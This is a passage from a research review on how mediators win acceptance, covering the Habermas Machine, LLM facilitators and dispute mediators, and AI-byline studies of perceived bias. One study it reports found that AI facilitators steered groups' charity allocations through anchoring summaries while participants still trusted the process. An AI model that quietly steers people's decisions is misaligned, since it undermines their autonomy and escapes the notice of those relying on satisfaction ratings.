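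Mediators can present one side's idea as their own, so that the receiving party has no opponent's name to react to. The party making the concession also benefits, because it can say that it gave way to a neutral person's suggestion. Carnevale and Choi (2000), in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, report that the first laboratory experiments on mediation, including one that Pruitt and Johnson published in 1970, found that negotiators could concede at a mediator's suggestion and still feel strong, especially when time was short and the negotiation was hostile.

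Carnevale and Choi use a case from 1954 to illustrate how a third party can make a concession easier. China was holding American pilots shot down over Korea, and Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN Secretary-General, asked Chou En-lai to release them. China made the concession to Hammarskjöld rather than to the United States, and the same request from President Eisenhower would have been much harder to grant.

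James Coben, a law professor and mediator, considers it a manipulative tactic for a mediator to present one side's proposal as the mediator's own. In an essay reprinted in the EDNY ADR Department's *Mediation Manipulation* (2019), he asks lawyers how often a mediator has done this to help them save face. Coben observes that experienced clients expect such tactics, while inexperienced ones are often unaware of them. An experienced party may therefore suspect that any suggestion from the mediator came from the other side, and devalue it anyway.

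A mediator can avoid some of this problem by writing a proposal that combines points from both sides. Such a proposal may have no single author to conceal, and the mediator can truthfully tell everyone how it was written. The same would hold for an AI that drafts a group statement from what all the members have written. But this works only if the parties don't see the mediator as belonging to the other side. If they do, they will devalue the mediator's proposal as they would the other side's.

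### Whether a fair hearing makes a bad result acceptable

Researchers on procedural justice study whether people will accept a result they dislike if they think the process was fair. Thibaut and Walker, whose work in the 1970s shaped the field, distinguished decision control, which is power over the outcome, from process control, which is power over the evidence and arguments that the third party hears. An arbitrator takes decision control away from the parties but may leave them a good deal of process control.

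In Thibaut and Walker's simulated trials, participants tended to prefer procedures in which the disputants, rather than the judge, controlled how each case was presented. Thibaut and Walker argued that people want this control largely because it helps them get a fair outcome. Lind and Tyler later argued that this can't be the only reason, because people value a chance to speak even when it has little effect on the decision. On their account, people infer whether their group respects them from how an authority treats them, so they look at whether the authority is neutral, has trustworthy motives and treats them with respect.

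The explanations lead to different advice for a mediator. If people want a voice only for its effect on the terms, a mediator who listens carefully but changes nothing has given them little. If being heard matters in itself, a party may think well of a process that produced poor terms. Nancy Welsh, in her work on court mediation, counts both voice and being heard as parts of procedural justice, along with even-handed and dignified treatment, according to a summary by RSI, which covers research on court dispute resolution. A party can have a voice without being heard, for instance when a mediator lets them talk for twenty minutes and then writes a summary that leaves out their main complaint.

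Tyler's research links judgements of fairness to willingness to accept a third party's decision. This is the best-known finding in the field, but it applies only indirectly to mediation. Someone who loses in court is bound by the ruling, and "accepting" it means obeying without resentment or an appeal. A party in mediation can refuse to sign. Fair treatment might persuade that party to keep negotiating and to return for the next dispute, without making it any more willing to accept poor terms in this one.

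Evidence from real mediation is less firm than the laboratory work. *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* cites studies in which people who used mediation were more satisfied with both process and outcome than people whose cases a court decided. But few researchers had assigned cases at random, and they cannot randomize which cases reach agreement. Parties who settle may have had easier disputes or more reasonable opponents. Heuer and Penrod (1987), in *Effect of Third-Party Behavior on Disputant Satisfaction*, describe a similar weakness in the evidence that disputants prefer mediation to arbitration, because that evidence came from correlational studies in industry and law.

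Fairness ratings also depend partly on the rater. People who generally trust others tend to rate a procedure as fairer, even when everyone has the same information about it. A mediator may therefore get lower ratings in a polarized dispute, where trust is scarce, than for the same conduct elsewhere.

Still, disputants notice how a mediator behaves. Garcia and colleagues happened to film a small-claims mediation in which a disputant accused the mediator of bias during the hearing. They traced the accusation to ordinary techniques that the mediator had applied unequally, such as summarising a party's story, representing its position and responding to its feelings. These are good practice when both sides receive them. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows how a party can infer favouritism without knowing anything about the mediator's background.

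### When even-handed conduct outweighs a known allegiance

In the experiments that come closest to testing whether a mediator's conduct or identity decides acceptance, researchers told people which party the mediator had ties to and then varied the mediator's proposals. Carnevale and Choi call bias from such ties source bias, and bias in the proposals content bias. If conduct decides acceptance, source bias should stop mattering once people have seen the proposals, whereas if identity decides it, even good proposals should not make a mediator with ties to the other side acceptable.

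Wittmer, Carnevale and Walker (1991), in *General Alignment and Overt Support in Biased Mediation*, used money-like incentives to make the mediator loyal to one side. Each participant negotiated with the help of a mediator whose payoff rose either when the participant's payoff rose or when it fell. The mediator then recommended terms that favoured the participant, treated both sides evenly or favoured the opponent.

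When a mediator aligned with the opponent recommended terms that favoured the participant, the participant mistrusted the terms and rated the mediator as less acceptable. Wittmer and colleagues call this the "Trojan horse" effect. From the participant's point of view, a mediator who gains when the participant loses has no obvious reason to be generous, so a generous offer probably hides something. An AI mediator that tried to win over a suspicious side by favouring it might meet the same reaction, and it would also give the other side a real grievance.

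The results also suggested that a third party's friendly alignment with a disputant can soften bad news, an effect the researchers call cushioning. This fits Kydd's argument that a party has reason to listen when a friendly mediator advises giving way.

The strongest evidence that a mediator's conduct matters comes from Carnevale and Arad's 1996 experiment. University students played negotiators and received recommendations from a mediator that was in fact a computer program. The researchers varied the mediator's supposed alignment and the bias in its recommendations. According to Carnevale and Choi's summary, students rated mediators who made even-handed suggestions as the fairest, and behaviour mattered more than alignment. The researchers again found the cushioning effect, along with a new effect they named "fairness pays", in which a mediator whom students expected to side with the opponent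 became more acceptable by making clearly even-handed proposals.

Together, the two experiments suggest that a mediator with a known allegiance to one side does best by being visibly fair. The other side suspects a trick if the mediator is generous to it, but sees even terms as a sign that the mediator is acting against its own interest. The Soviet Union had closer ties to India than to Pakistan, and Premier Aleksei Kosygin seems to have understood this when he mediated between them at Tashkent in 1966. According to Carnevale and Choi, he tried to keep Soviet press coverage balanced and even alternated which country's name came first.

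Results were less encouraging among people with a real stake in a conflict. In *Partisanship Effects in Judgments of Fairness and Trust in Third Parties*, Arad and Carnevale (1994) asked pro-Israeli and neutral participants to evaluate a third party's proposals for resolving the conflict in Jerusalem. The proposals were either pro-Israeli or even-handed. The researchers described the third party as pro-Israeli, pro-Palestinian, neutral or of unknown views, which made 16 combinations of participant group, proposal and description.

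Neutral participants decided whether to trust the third party by how even-handed its proposal was. Pro-Israeli participants decided by how much the proposal favoured their own side, whether or not it was even-handed. However fair the proposal was, neutral participants also trusted the third party labelled neutral, and pro-Israeli participants trusted the one labelled pro-Israeli. When a pro-Israeli and a pro-Palestinian third party made the same even-handed proposal, pro-Israeli participants trusted the pro-Israeli one more.

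One likely reason for the difference is that the students in the 1996 experiment had no loyalties beyond their assigned roles. Participants in a laboratory negotiation can also accept an equal division of the gains as fair without giving up any conviction. In a dispute over Jerusalem, the sides disagree about what a fair division would be, and a partisan may see an "even" proposal as a concession to people with a weaker claim, which is the mechanism behind the hostile media effect. If this explanation is right, even-handed conduct can overcome a known allegiance mainly where the parties already agree on what counts as even-handed. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the explanation remains untested.

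In *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, Malhotra and Ginges (2010) point out that a party may prefer a deal that looks equally attractive to both sides over one that favors its own, because the other side is more likely to carry out the balanced deal. They examined this with data on Israeli support for the Geneva Accords, an unofficial peace agreement that Israeli and Palestinian delegations negotiated in 2003. A mediator might therefore do better by explaining why balanced terms will last than by insisting that they are just.

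Cushioning is also a psychological reason to use balanced teams like those Menninga studied in civil wars. If people take bad news better from a friend, each side could hear it from the mediator it considers closer. Carnevale and Choi suggested that this might help the United States and China in their 1998 talks with North and South Korea, where each power could cushion bad news for its ally and gain credit with the other side for fairness. They had no measurements from the talks.

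These experiments mostly did not test whether a mediator would be acceptable to both sides. The Jerusalem study had no pro-Palestinian participants, so it can't show whether any combination of label and proposal would have satisfied both camps. In the negotiation tasks used in the 1991 and 1996 experiments, the researchers assigned both the interests and the mediator's loyalty. Real disputants may doubt a mediator's stated allegiance, discover a hidden one, or change their minds over months of talks.

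Trusting a mediator also doesn't guarantee a better outcome. Casella and Friedman ran a laboratory conflict in which participants could send messages through a mediator. Participants were significantly more sincere with the mediator, as theory predicted, but they avoided conflict no more often, even when the mediator was a computer running the program that in theory should have produced the most peace. That program depended on nearly complete honesty, and small departures from the truth caused significantly more conflict.

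Arad and Carnevale warn, based on the Jerusalem study, that a mediator may need the trust of outsiders as well as disputants, and that even-handed behaviour that impresses the outsiders is likely to look biased to the disputants. Developers who ask neutral raters whether an AI mediator's drafts are fair will learn how it looks to people who judge by even-handedness, and could release a system that both sides reject.

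## Experiments in which an AI mediates between people

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for divided groups, with 5,734 people in Britain. Group members preferred the machine's statements about their own disagreements to those of human mediators. A separate panel that had taken no part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer than the mediators' but not fairer.

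The system's makers, most of them at Google DeepMind, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The members of a group never talk to each other. As in a caucus, the machine takes each person's view in private and then proposes wording to everyone. A group usually has five members and spends about 15 minutes on a question:

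1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, given what that member wrote.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
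5. The members rate and rank these statements, and the same voting rule picks a winner from their real rankings.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to write new statements, the members rank those, and everyone then chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

Tessler and colleagues trained both models on data from earlier groups. The writing model learned from statements that participants had rated highly. The predicting model learned from their rankings, and gives every statement a score for every member. If two statements have scores r₁ and r₂ for someone, the predicted chance that this person prefers the first is

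e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent.

In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers credit the predicted rankings and the vote with most of the system's success in producing statements that groups endorse.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the candidate statements in pairs. It gives each member an equal vote, but that doesn't protect a minority. Suppose three members support a policy and two oppose it. Statement A leans toward the supporters, C leans toward the opponents, and B is a compromise. The supporters rank them A, B, C and the opponents rank them C, B, A. Statement A wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two, even though two members rank it last and nobody ranks B last.

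A rule based only on the least satisfied member would choose B. The 2026 essay notes that a forerunner of the machine was tested with such a rule, which is close to max-min agreement, and that organisers could change the vote to give minorities more weight. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) goes further and argues for guarantees of minority influence that hold in every possible deliberation. The smaller side in a polarized dispute would have good reason to ask for such a guarantee, since it has to live with the statement its own group gets, however the machine treats minorities on average.

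### The contest with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received instructions on writing a good group statement and earned a bonus whenever the group liked theirs best. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the machine and one from the human mediator. They preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher in quality.

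Many people still preferred the human's version, since 56 percent is a little under three votes to two in a group of five. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings, but the machine's advantage in endorsement remained when the researchers controlled for length. These rounds had no critiques, so the human mediators were compared with only the first half of the machine's procedure.

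Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements, so the experiment shows that people will endorse a statement about their own disagreement while knowing that an AI may have written it. The researchers did not vary what they told people about the algorithm, so the experiment can't show whether knowing about it raised or lowered endorsement. It also can't show who would have refused to take part, because everyone had signed up for a paid study. In research summarised in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), people were less willing to join a deliberation that an AI would facilitate.

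The outside panel of 155 people judged the same kind of statements on nine qualities. Its verdict on fairness was less favourable than the paper's abstract suggests:

| Quality | Machine's statements compared with human mediators' |
|---|---|
| Clear and informative | Better |
| Illogical | Less |
| Captures the majority's perspective | Better |
| Represents the writer's own opinion | Less |
| Gives a fair summary of the opinions | No significant difference |
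| Includes the minority's view | No significant difference |
| Polarizing | No significant difference |

According to the abstract, participants rated the AI's statements as more "informative, clear, and unbiased". The significant result closest to "unbiased" is that outsiders thought the machine's statements less likely to represent the writer's own opinion. This is an advantage, because each human mediator was a member of the public who might have had a view on the question. But a losing side would want to know whether the summary was fair and included its view, and the panel saw no significant difference between machine and human on either point.

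Also, the people who judged bias had not taken part in the discussions. In the Jerusalem experiment, neutral participants and partisans used different standards to decide whom to trust, so even a better result from the outside panel would not have shown that both sides of a group considered the machine neutral.

Members cared whether the machine used their criticisms. They preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. People might simply favour a later statement after putting in more work, so Tessler and colleagues tested another 50 groups. Everyone in these groups wrote critiques, but only one version of the machine saw them, and members ranked its statements higher than the other version's.

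Members had the same chance to object to both versions, so that chance alone can't explain which one they preferred. A mediator that collects objections and then ignores them would probably lose some of the benefit of giving people a voice.

### Which way opinions moved

Members rated how much they agreed with a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high," before and after their discussions. The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side. A group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points, and one that splits three to two scores 20.

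In the three main sets of groups, the score rose by an average of about eight points. The score rises by 40 when one person in a group of five moves from the smaller side to the larger, so the average change is equivalent to one such move in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

Reading opposing opinions was not enough to produce this change, since agreement did not rise in another 75 groups whose members rated each other's opinions without a mediator. The mediator may not need to be an AI, because opinions converged about as much in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the process of private mediation may matter more than anything specific to the AI.

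Convergence of views is different from acceptance of the mediator. Two people can endorse a statement that accurately describes their disagreement without changing their minds. A person can also move toward the majority's view while thinking the mediator favoured the majority.

About 77 percent of the discussions in the main groups started with some disagreement. The majority gained more than the minority. It grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, depending on the set, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.

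To test whether the statements favoured the majority, Tessler and colleagues converted every opinion and statement into 768 numbers representing its meaning. They then placed each text on a line from "disagree" to "agree". If the majority's opinions average 1 on this line and the minority's average 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. The minority's average weight was 0.29 in the first statements, matching its average 29 percent share of the members, and rose to 0.36 in the revised statements. They infer that the first statement suits the majority, the minority objects, and the revision gives the minority's views more weight.

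So the machine did not simply write for the larger side, even though its voting rule would allow that. But the measure only partly captures what people believe, since an opinion's place on the line correlated at 0.64 with its author's stated position. A statement can also move toward the minority's position and still omit the reason its members care about most. The main endorsement figures pool the whole group, so they don't show whether both sides accepted the statements.

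The researchers repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the British population. All groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent. The evidence of rising support was weaker for encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero. Opinion on Brexit, probably the most entrenched of the nine issues, did not change.

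An opponent of easier asylum might reasonably ask whether the machine had swayed the groups. Tessler and colleagues checked by calculating what share of each group's statements fell on the "agree" side of its members' median opinion. Groups that saw a larger share of these statements did not move significantly further toward "agree" (p = .15). The estimate was slightly positive, so the test doesn't exclude a small effect. Because the test compares groups, it would also miss a slant that affected all of them equally. The result is reassuring about one way the model could have moved opinion, but it does not prove that the model has no slant.

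### Objections to the experiment

The human mediators were beginners with a page of instructions and a bonus, so the machine's win over them is little evidence of how it would compare with professionals. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that they used no professionals, and say the machine's main advantage is practical. It writes a statement within seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. In principle it could also handle hundreds of opinions, but the researchers tested no group with more than five discussants. According to the 2026 essay, optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements.

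The researchers also chose what people discussed. A language model generated 10,000 questions, and the researchers vetted them, partly to reduce the risk of offensive comments, and kept about 5,500. They treat the vetting as a safeguard because the machine cannot check facts or moderate a discussion and may turn harmful opinions into a harmful statement. The precaution is sensible, but it probably also removed some of the disputes in which people would be least likely to accept a mediator.

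Members of these groups did not have to bargain. Endorsing a statement required no sacrifice and bound nobody to a policy, so members had little reason to hide how much they would concede. In Fey and Ramsay's model, such concealment is why a mediator with no outside information fails. The 2026 essay acknowledges that participants could misstate their opinions to pull the group statement their way, and it leaves open whether people would deliberate in good faith if the political stakes were real.

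The sides were also weaker than those in a polarized dispute, because the researchers defined the majority and minority separately for each question. Two people could disagree about the voting age but agree about the health service. The machine combined the opinions into one text without attributing any part to a party, which removes the usual trigger for reactive devaluation. A real mediator could do the same, but parties who already know each other's demands would often recognise whose idea was whose.

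*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not hold that deliberation should be structured to produce consensus. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who never meet are not deliberating. He notes that the researchers did not measure whether members came to respect or trust each other, and warns that people who assume an AI is neutral may examine its statements less critically.

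Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair, even if they disagree. They also accept that private mediation doesn't build the relationships people can form in person. According to the 2026 essay, participants in the original experiments felt most of the time that they had affected the outcome, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is some evidence that they accepted the process, but it doesn't show how the two sides regarded each other, which was Sætra's point. That might matter more than the statement in a dispute between neighbours.

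### AI facilitators in live groups

More recent experiments have put an AI into the conversation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide real donations among charities. Each group held three five-minute discussions. In the larger of the paper's two studies, with 225 groups, one discussion had no facilitator, one had an AI that mainly summarised, and one had an AI that asked questions when it detected problems such as premature agreement.

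Participants preferred having an AI facilitator, but neither version produced significantly more consensus. Consensus had little room to improve, since the median group in the first round already scored 91 out of 100 after its discussion.

The facilitators did change where the money went. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, groups with the questioning AI gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget, and groups with the summarising AI gave it 3.8 points less. Both differences were statistically significant, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Based on the transcripts, they think one cause was that the AI kept restating the divisions people had proposed, which could make an outlying proposal seem more legitimate or turn it into an anchor. For example, if two members want to give a charity 40 percent and a third suggests 10,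 a summary that lists both figures is accurate but may give the 10 percent figure more influence than it would otherwise have had.

Participants often said they liked the facilitators because everyone was included. But people's shares of the conversation were no more equal with an AI present, and human members sent slightly fewer messages. Parisi and colleagues report that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI influenced the allocations. People can therefore be happy with a facilitator that is influencing their decision, so a developer who relies on satisfaction ratings to detect bias may miss it. The members did not belong to opposed camps, however, so this doesn't show that a partisan would have missed the steering.

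People who cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer having no facilitator (r = −.32). This is encouraging for mediation, where the parties usually care a lot. But in the television study, more involved viewers saw more bias against their side. People who care a lot may want help and also be quicker to suspect the helper, and the charity task gave participants little reason for suspicion.

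In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) told people in advance what kind of facilitator they would have. They assigned 281 groups of five Americans to a human facilitator, an AI facilitator, a single written reminder to share information, or no help. Each group had to choose a city for a sporting event, and the members held different facts about the options. The AI increased how much information people shared, with limited harm to their attitudes toward the facilitator, the group or the task. Neither the human nor the AI significantly improved the final choice.

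So telling people that the facilitator is an AI doesn't necessarily turn them against it. But these groups had a common goal and no side to defend. The AI and human facilitators also behaved differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of telling people.

In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues cite a study of Stanford's online deliberation platform by Gelauff and colleagues (2023). Participants rated AI-facilitated discussions as highly as human-moderated ones on several measures, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments. In this kind of deliberation, the moderator mostly manages the conversation and makes sure everyone can speak. It doesn't have to describe a disagreement in words that both sides accept, so it has fewer opportunities to seem biased.

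The experiment closest to an American dispute with opposed sides used AI before the discussion rather than during it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,173 people for three-person discussions of work requirements for Medicaid, police use of live facial recognition, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. They tried to put at least one supporter and one opponent in each group, but about half of the broadcasting groups and a sixth of the facial recognition groups ended up one-sided.

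Before a group discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without a chatbot, or watched an unrelated video. The groups then talked without an AI. Groups whose members had used the chatbot had discussions that were 0.31 standard deviations better than those of the video groups, and the benefit was largest where members disagreed. Members of the chatbot groups also reported more empathy for opponents.

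The chatbot ran on the same language model that scored the discussions. The researchers checked the scoring against a second model and against human judgements of 108 messages, and report high reliability.

Participants who used the chatbot tended to change their opinions during the private session, while the others changed theirs during the group discussion. In the roommate experiment, Bergen and Kraus saw a hint that talking privately with an affirming AI could entrench people. Li and colleagues' result suggests that this depends on what the AI does, since their chatbot was instructed to stay neutral and explore opposing views. But a private conversation that changes minds before the sides meet deserves scrutiny, because the other side can't see what the AI said. These groups were divided by policy, not by party, and the researchers did not measure whether both sides would accept the AI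 as a mediator.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and answering many opinions takes more time than most people have. To accept this arrangement, a person would have to trust their representative to state their view correctly, as well as trusting the system that combines the views.

### Disputes between two people

Disputes over money and blame are closer to ordinary mediation, and *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of language models on them. The researchers invented 50 disputes, each with four messages between the parties, and had both GPT-4o and people write the mediator's next message. The human writers were co-authors of the paper without training in mediation. Evaluators who did not know who had written each message preferred the model's in 60 percent of cases and rated it at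 least as good as the human's in 84 percent. On each quality they assessed, including neutrality and impartiality, they rated the model's message equal or better in 80 to 96 percent of cases.

The human writers often proposed very specific solutions or said who was at fault, and the evaluators marked them down for it. In one dispute, A wanted B to delete a picture of A from social media, and B refused and made fun of A. The human mediator told B to delete it because keeping it was illegal. The model asked both to be respectful and suggested that B post a different image that both would enjoy. The evaluator preferred the model's message, which sounds more impartial but doesn't tell B to take down the original picture. The disputants were fictional, so nobody could ask them, but a real person in A's position might well have thought the message favoured B.

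In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues got a similar result with an earlier version of the basketball jersey dispute. They showed 106 people an intervention by an AI and one by a novice human, without saying which was which. Seventy-one preferred the AI's intervention and 35 preferred the human's. The raters were again observers with no refund at stake.

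The same paper describes 98 disputes in which the buyer, seller and novice mediator were all human. Buyers and sellers both rated the fairness of the process afterwards. Most of the other studies lack such evidence from both sides, but these ratings don't show how people would judge an AI mediator. Disputes ended in agreement 81 percent of the time when the mediator stepped in and 77 percent when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mediators thought more highly of their own performance than the buyers and sellers did.

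Hale and colleagues then asked a language model when it would have intervened in each conversation, and counted how many messages separated its choice from the human mediator's. If the mediator stepped in after the third message and the model would have done so after the fifth, the distance is two. Disputants rated the process as fairer when the mediator's timing was closer to the model's. In the half of disputes where the timing was closer, 11 percent ended in an impasse, compared with 29 percent in the other half.

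No disputant in this study dealt with an AI mediator, so these figures don't show that the model would have mediated well. The results could also depend on how heated each dispute was. In a calm dispute, neither the human mediator nor the model has much reason to intervene, so their timing matches, and the parties are likely to settle anyway. This can't fully explain the results, because people also rated the process as fairer when the mediator intervened for the same kind of reason as the model, and that comparison left out disputes with no intervention. But heated disputes may still be harder both to settle and to interpret.

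Hale and Gratch tested an AI mediator in their jersey experiment. Walkaways were least common with the AI mediator, but the differences were not significant. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that, compared with the human mediator, the AI could have produced anywhere from 30 percentage points fewer walkaways to 8 points more. The experiment was too small to tell whether an AI mediator helps people settle.

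The study produced clearer evidence about emotion. Another language model scored the sellers' messages for anger, fear and sadness on a combined scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator spoke to 0.18 just after. Tempers might cool after a heated moment without any mediator, so Hale and Gratch also marked the points in the unmediated disputes where the AI would have stepped in. They found no significant fall at those points, or after the human mediators' messages. The scoring model's anger scores correlated reasonably well with human ratings (r = .58), but its scores for sadness and fear hardly did.

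The AI mediator's frequent proposals for trade-offs could help only where the two sides had something to trade. Each seller divided 100 points among the refund, the two reviews and the apologies, and Hale and Gratch measured the room for trading as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two sides' points. The buyer always put 57 points on the refund and 14 on keeping their own review. A seller with the same priorities would score 0, because both sides would care most about the same thing. If the seller instead put 70 points on getting the buyer's review removed and 10 on each of the other issues, the score would be about 0.59, and the seller could offer a refund in exchange for the review's removal.

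The AI's advantage over the human mediators in combined gains grew as this score rose, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .056). Many polarized disputes would score near 0, because both sides care most about the same issue and want opposite things. An AI that is good at finding trades may have less to offer there. Both kinds of mediator could also see the sides' points from the start, whereas a real mediator would have to get that information from parties who may have reasons to hide it.

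Hale and Gratch had GPT-4o play every buyer to create angry disputes that needed a mediator. This seems to have changed the disputes a great deal, since more than half of the unmediated ones ended in impasse, compared with about one in five when people played both roles in the earlier studies. An AI mediator's results in disputes between a person and an AI may therefore be a poor guide to how two people would respond to it.

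The paper doesn't make clear whether the sellers thought the mediator was human or AI. Hale and Gratch told them after the dispute that the other parties were AI, but don't report what the sellers were told beforehand. Sellers with an AI mediator waited about five minutes in an online lobby, as if the system were finding people to join them, so some may have assumed that the mediator was human. The sellers answered questions about their impressions of the system, but the paper gives no rating of the mediator's fairness or neutrality. It therefore can't show whether the sellers accepted an AI as their mediator, or whether a human buyer would have accepted the same mediator.

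## Experiments that change only what people are told about the source

The sellers in the basketball jersey dispute may have thought their AI mediator was a person, so researchers can't tell from their reactions whether the label "AI" helps or hurts. To test the label's effect, researchers can give every participant the same text and change only its stated source.

None of these experiments measured acceptance of a mediator, because no participant had a dispute for the source to help settle. Some measured how biased a news article seemed, which is close to perceived neutrality. Others measured people's interest in joining a discussion, which is closer to entry into mediation, or how far a chatbot changed their minds.

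### Whether an AI byline makes a text seem fairer

The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that machines are objective because they lack human motives. Someone who relies on it doesn't check the text for bias, because knowing that a machine wrote it seems to be enough. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* traces the idea to a 2001 experiment by Sundar and Nass, in which people found news more credible when they thought a machine, rather than a journalist, had selected it. If disputants reason this way, an AI mediator has an advantage that a human can't easily match, because the parties may wonder whether even a fair human mediator's background makes them biased.

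Cloudy and colleagues (2021) tested whether the heuristic could weaken the hostile media effect. They showed people a Facebook preview of a news story about abortion, with a neutral headline announcing findings from a new report. People who thought an AI had written the story were more inclined to credit it with a machine's objectivity, and those who did saw less hostile bias. The reduction was larger among people with more extreme attitudes, whom a mediator most needs to reassure.

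This effect is indirect, so it is weaker evidence than it may sound. Cloudy and colleagues assigned the byline at random but could not randomly assign the belief that machines are objective. People who hold that belief might see less bias for some other reason, such as being more trusting in general. The preview also contained no arguments, so it gave partisans little to object to.

The same team reported two further experiments, with 235 and 279 American adults, in *Ai journalists and reduction of perceived hostile media bias* (2022). They again found that an AI byline triggered the machine heuristic, which in turn lowered perceived bias. The strength of this effect depended on how far the reader's ideology was from the news organisation's, and the pattern differed between abortion and COVID-19 vaccine mandates. So an AI label may not cancel what people already think of the organisation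 behind it.

*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (Kubin and von Sikorski) used a full article instead of a headline. The article gave three arguments for gun regulation and three against, and was presented as coming from *USA Today*. The byline named a journalist called Charlie Miller, an AI called JAMIE, or both. Readers then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they thought the author leaned to one side.

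| Change in perceived author bias with the AI byline, compared with the journalist | September 2022 (408 people) | November 2022 (789 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All readers | −0.53 | −0.38 |
| Readers with a negative attitude to AI | −0.80 | −0.71 |
| Readers with a moderate attitude | −0.49 | −0.39 |
| Readers with a positive attitude | −0.25 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |

The overall reductions are about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations, a modest effect for changing one name. Huh and colleagues had expected the AI byline to work best on people who liked AI, but it worked best on people with a low opinion of it. They suggest that these people did not expect AI to write such a competent article, and were pleasantly surprised into a better view of the author. If so, the benefit may not last, because both experiments took place in the autumn of 2022, when far fewer people had used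 a chatbot, and a competent AI text surprises hardly anyone now.

The pattern itself is also in some doubt, because the paper describes its attitude questions, such as whether AI will benefit humankind, as running from 1 for "agree" to 7 for "disagree". A high score would then mean a negative attitude, so the finding holds only if the researchers reversed the scores before labelling the groups. If they did not, the byline worked on people who liked AI, as the researchers had originally predicted. The overall reduction doesn't depend on how the attitude questions were scored.

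Huh and colleagues also dropped about a fifth of the people they recruited, mostly for failing to identify the author. They had planned this, and it makes sense for testing a byline, but it leaves out readers who give bylines little attention. The main results pool supporters and opponents of gun regulation, so they don't show whether the AI byline reassured both sides equally.

The joint byline was less effective. Adding JAMIE's name to Charlie Miller's made no significant difference overall in either experiment, and in the second it helped only among readers with a positive attitude to AI. One explanation the researchers offer is that readers suspect the journalist of using only the parts of the AI's material that suit him. Disputants might have the same suspicion about a human mediator who works with an AI. Keeping a human in charge is often sensible for other reasons, but it may stop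 the AI from seeming neutral.

### Results that point the other way

Other experiments found no such benefit. In *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, Jia and Liu (2021) had 511 Americans read 15 headlines about Donald Trump, attributed to a staff reporter, an algorithm or both. Readers rated each headline from −5 (strongly biased against Trump) to +5 (strongly biased in his favour). The gap between the two camps' average ratings of the same headlines is the most useful measure for a mediator, because a label that made a text acceptable to both would shrink it.

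The gap did not shrink. For neutral headlines it was 0.88 points with the algorithm's byline and 0.48 with the reporter's. For headlines favourable to Trump it was 0.78 and 0.18. These differences between bylines were not statistically significant, so they don't show that the algorithm widened the gap, but they give no sign that it narrowed it. Readers rated algorithms as less credible sources than human reporters, at 3.75 against 4.19 on a seven-point scale. A computer program had written many of the headlines by altering real ones, and some were slightly ungrammatical, which may have affected how people judged all the supposed authors.

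In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more trustworthy and which they would rather read. The posts varied in several ways at once, including the outlet (Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious "AI News") and whether the byline named a person or an AI, so that the researchers could estimate how much each feature contributed to the choice.

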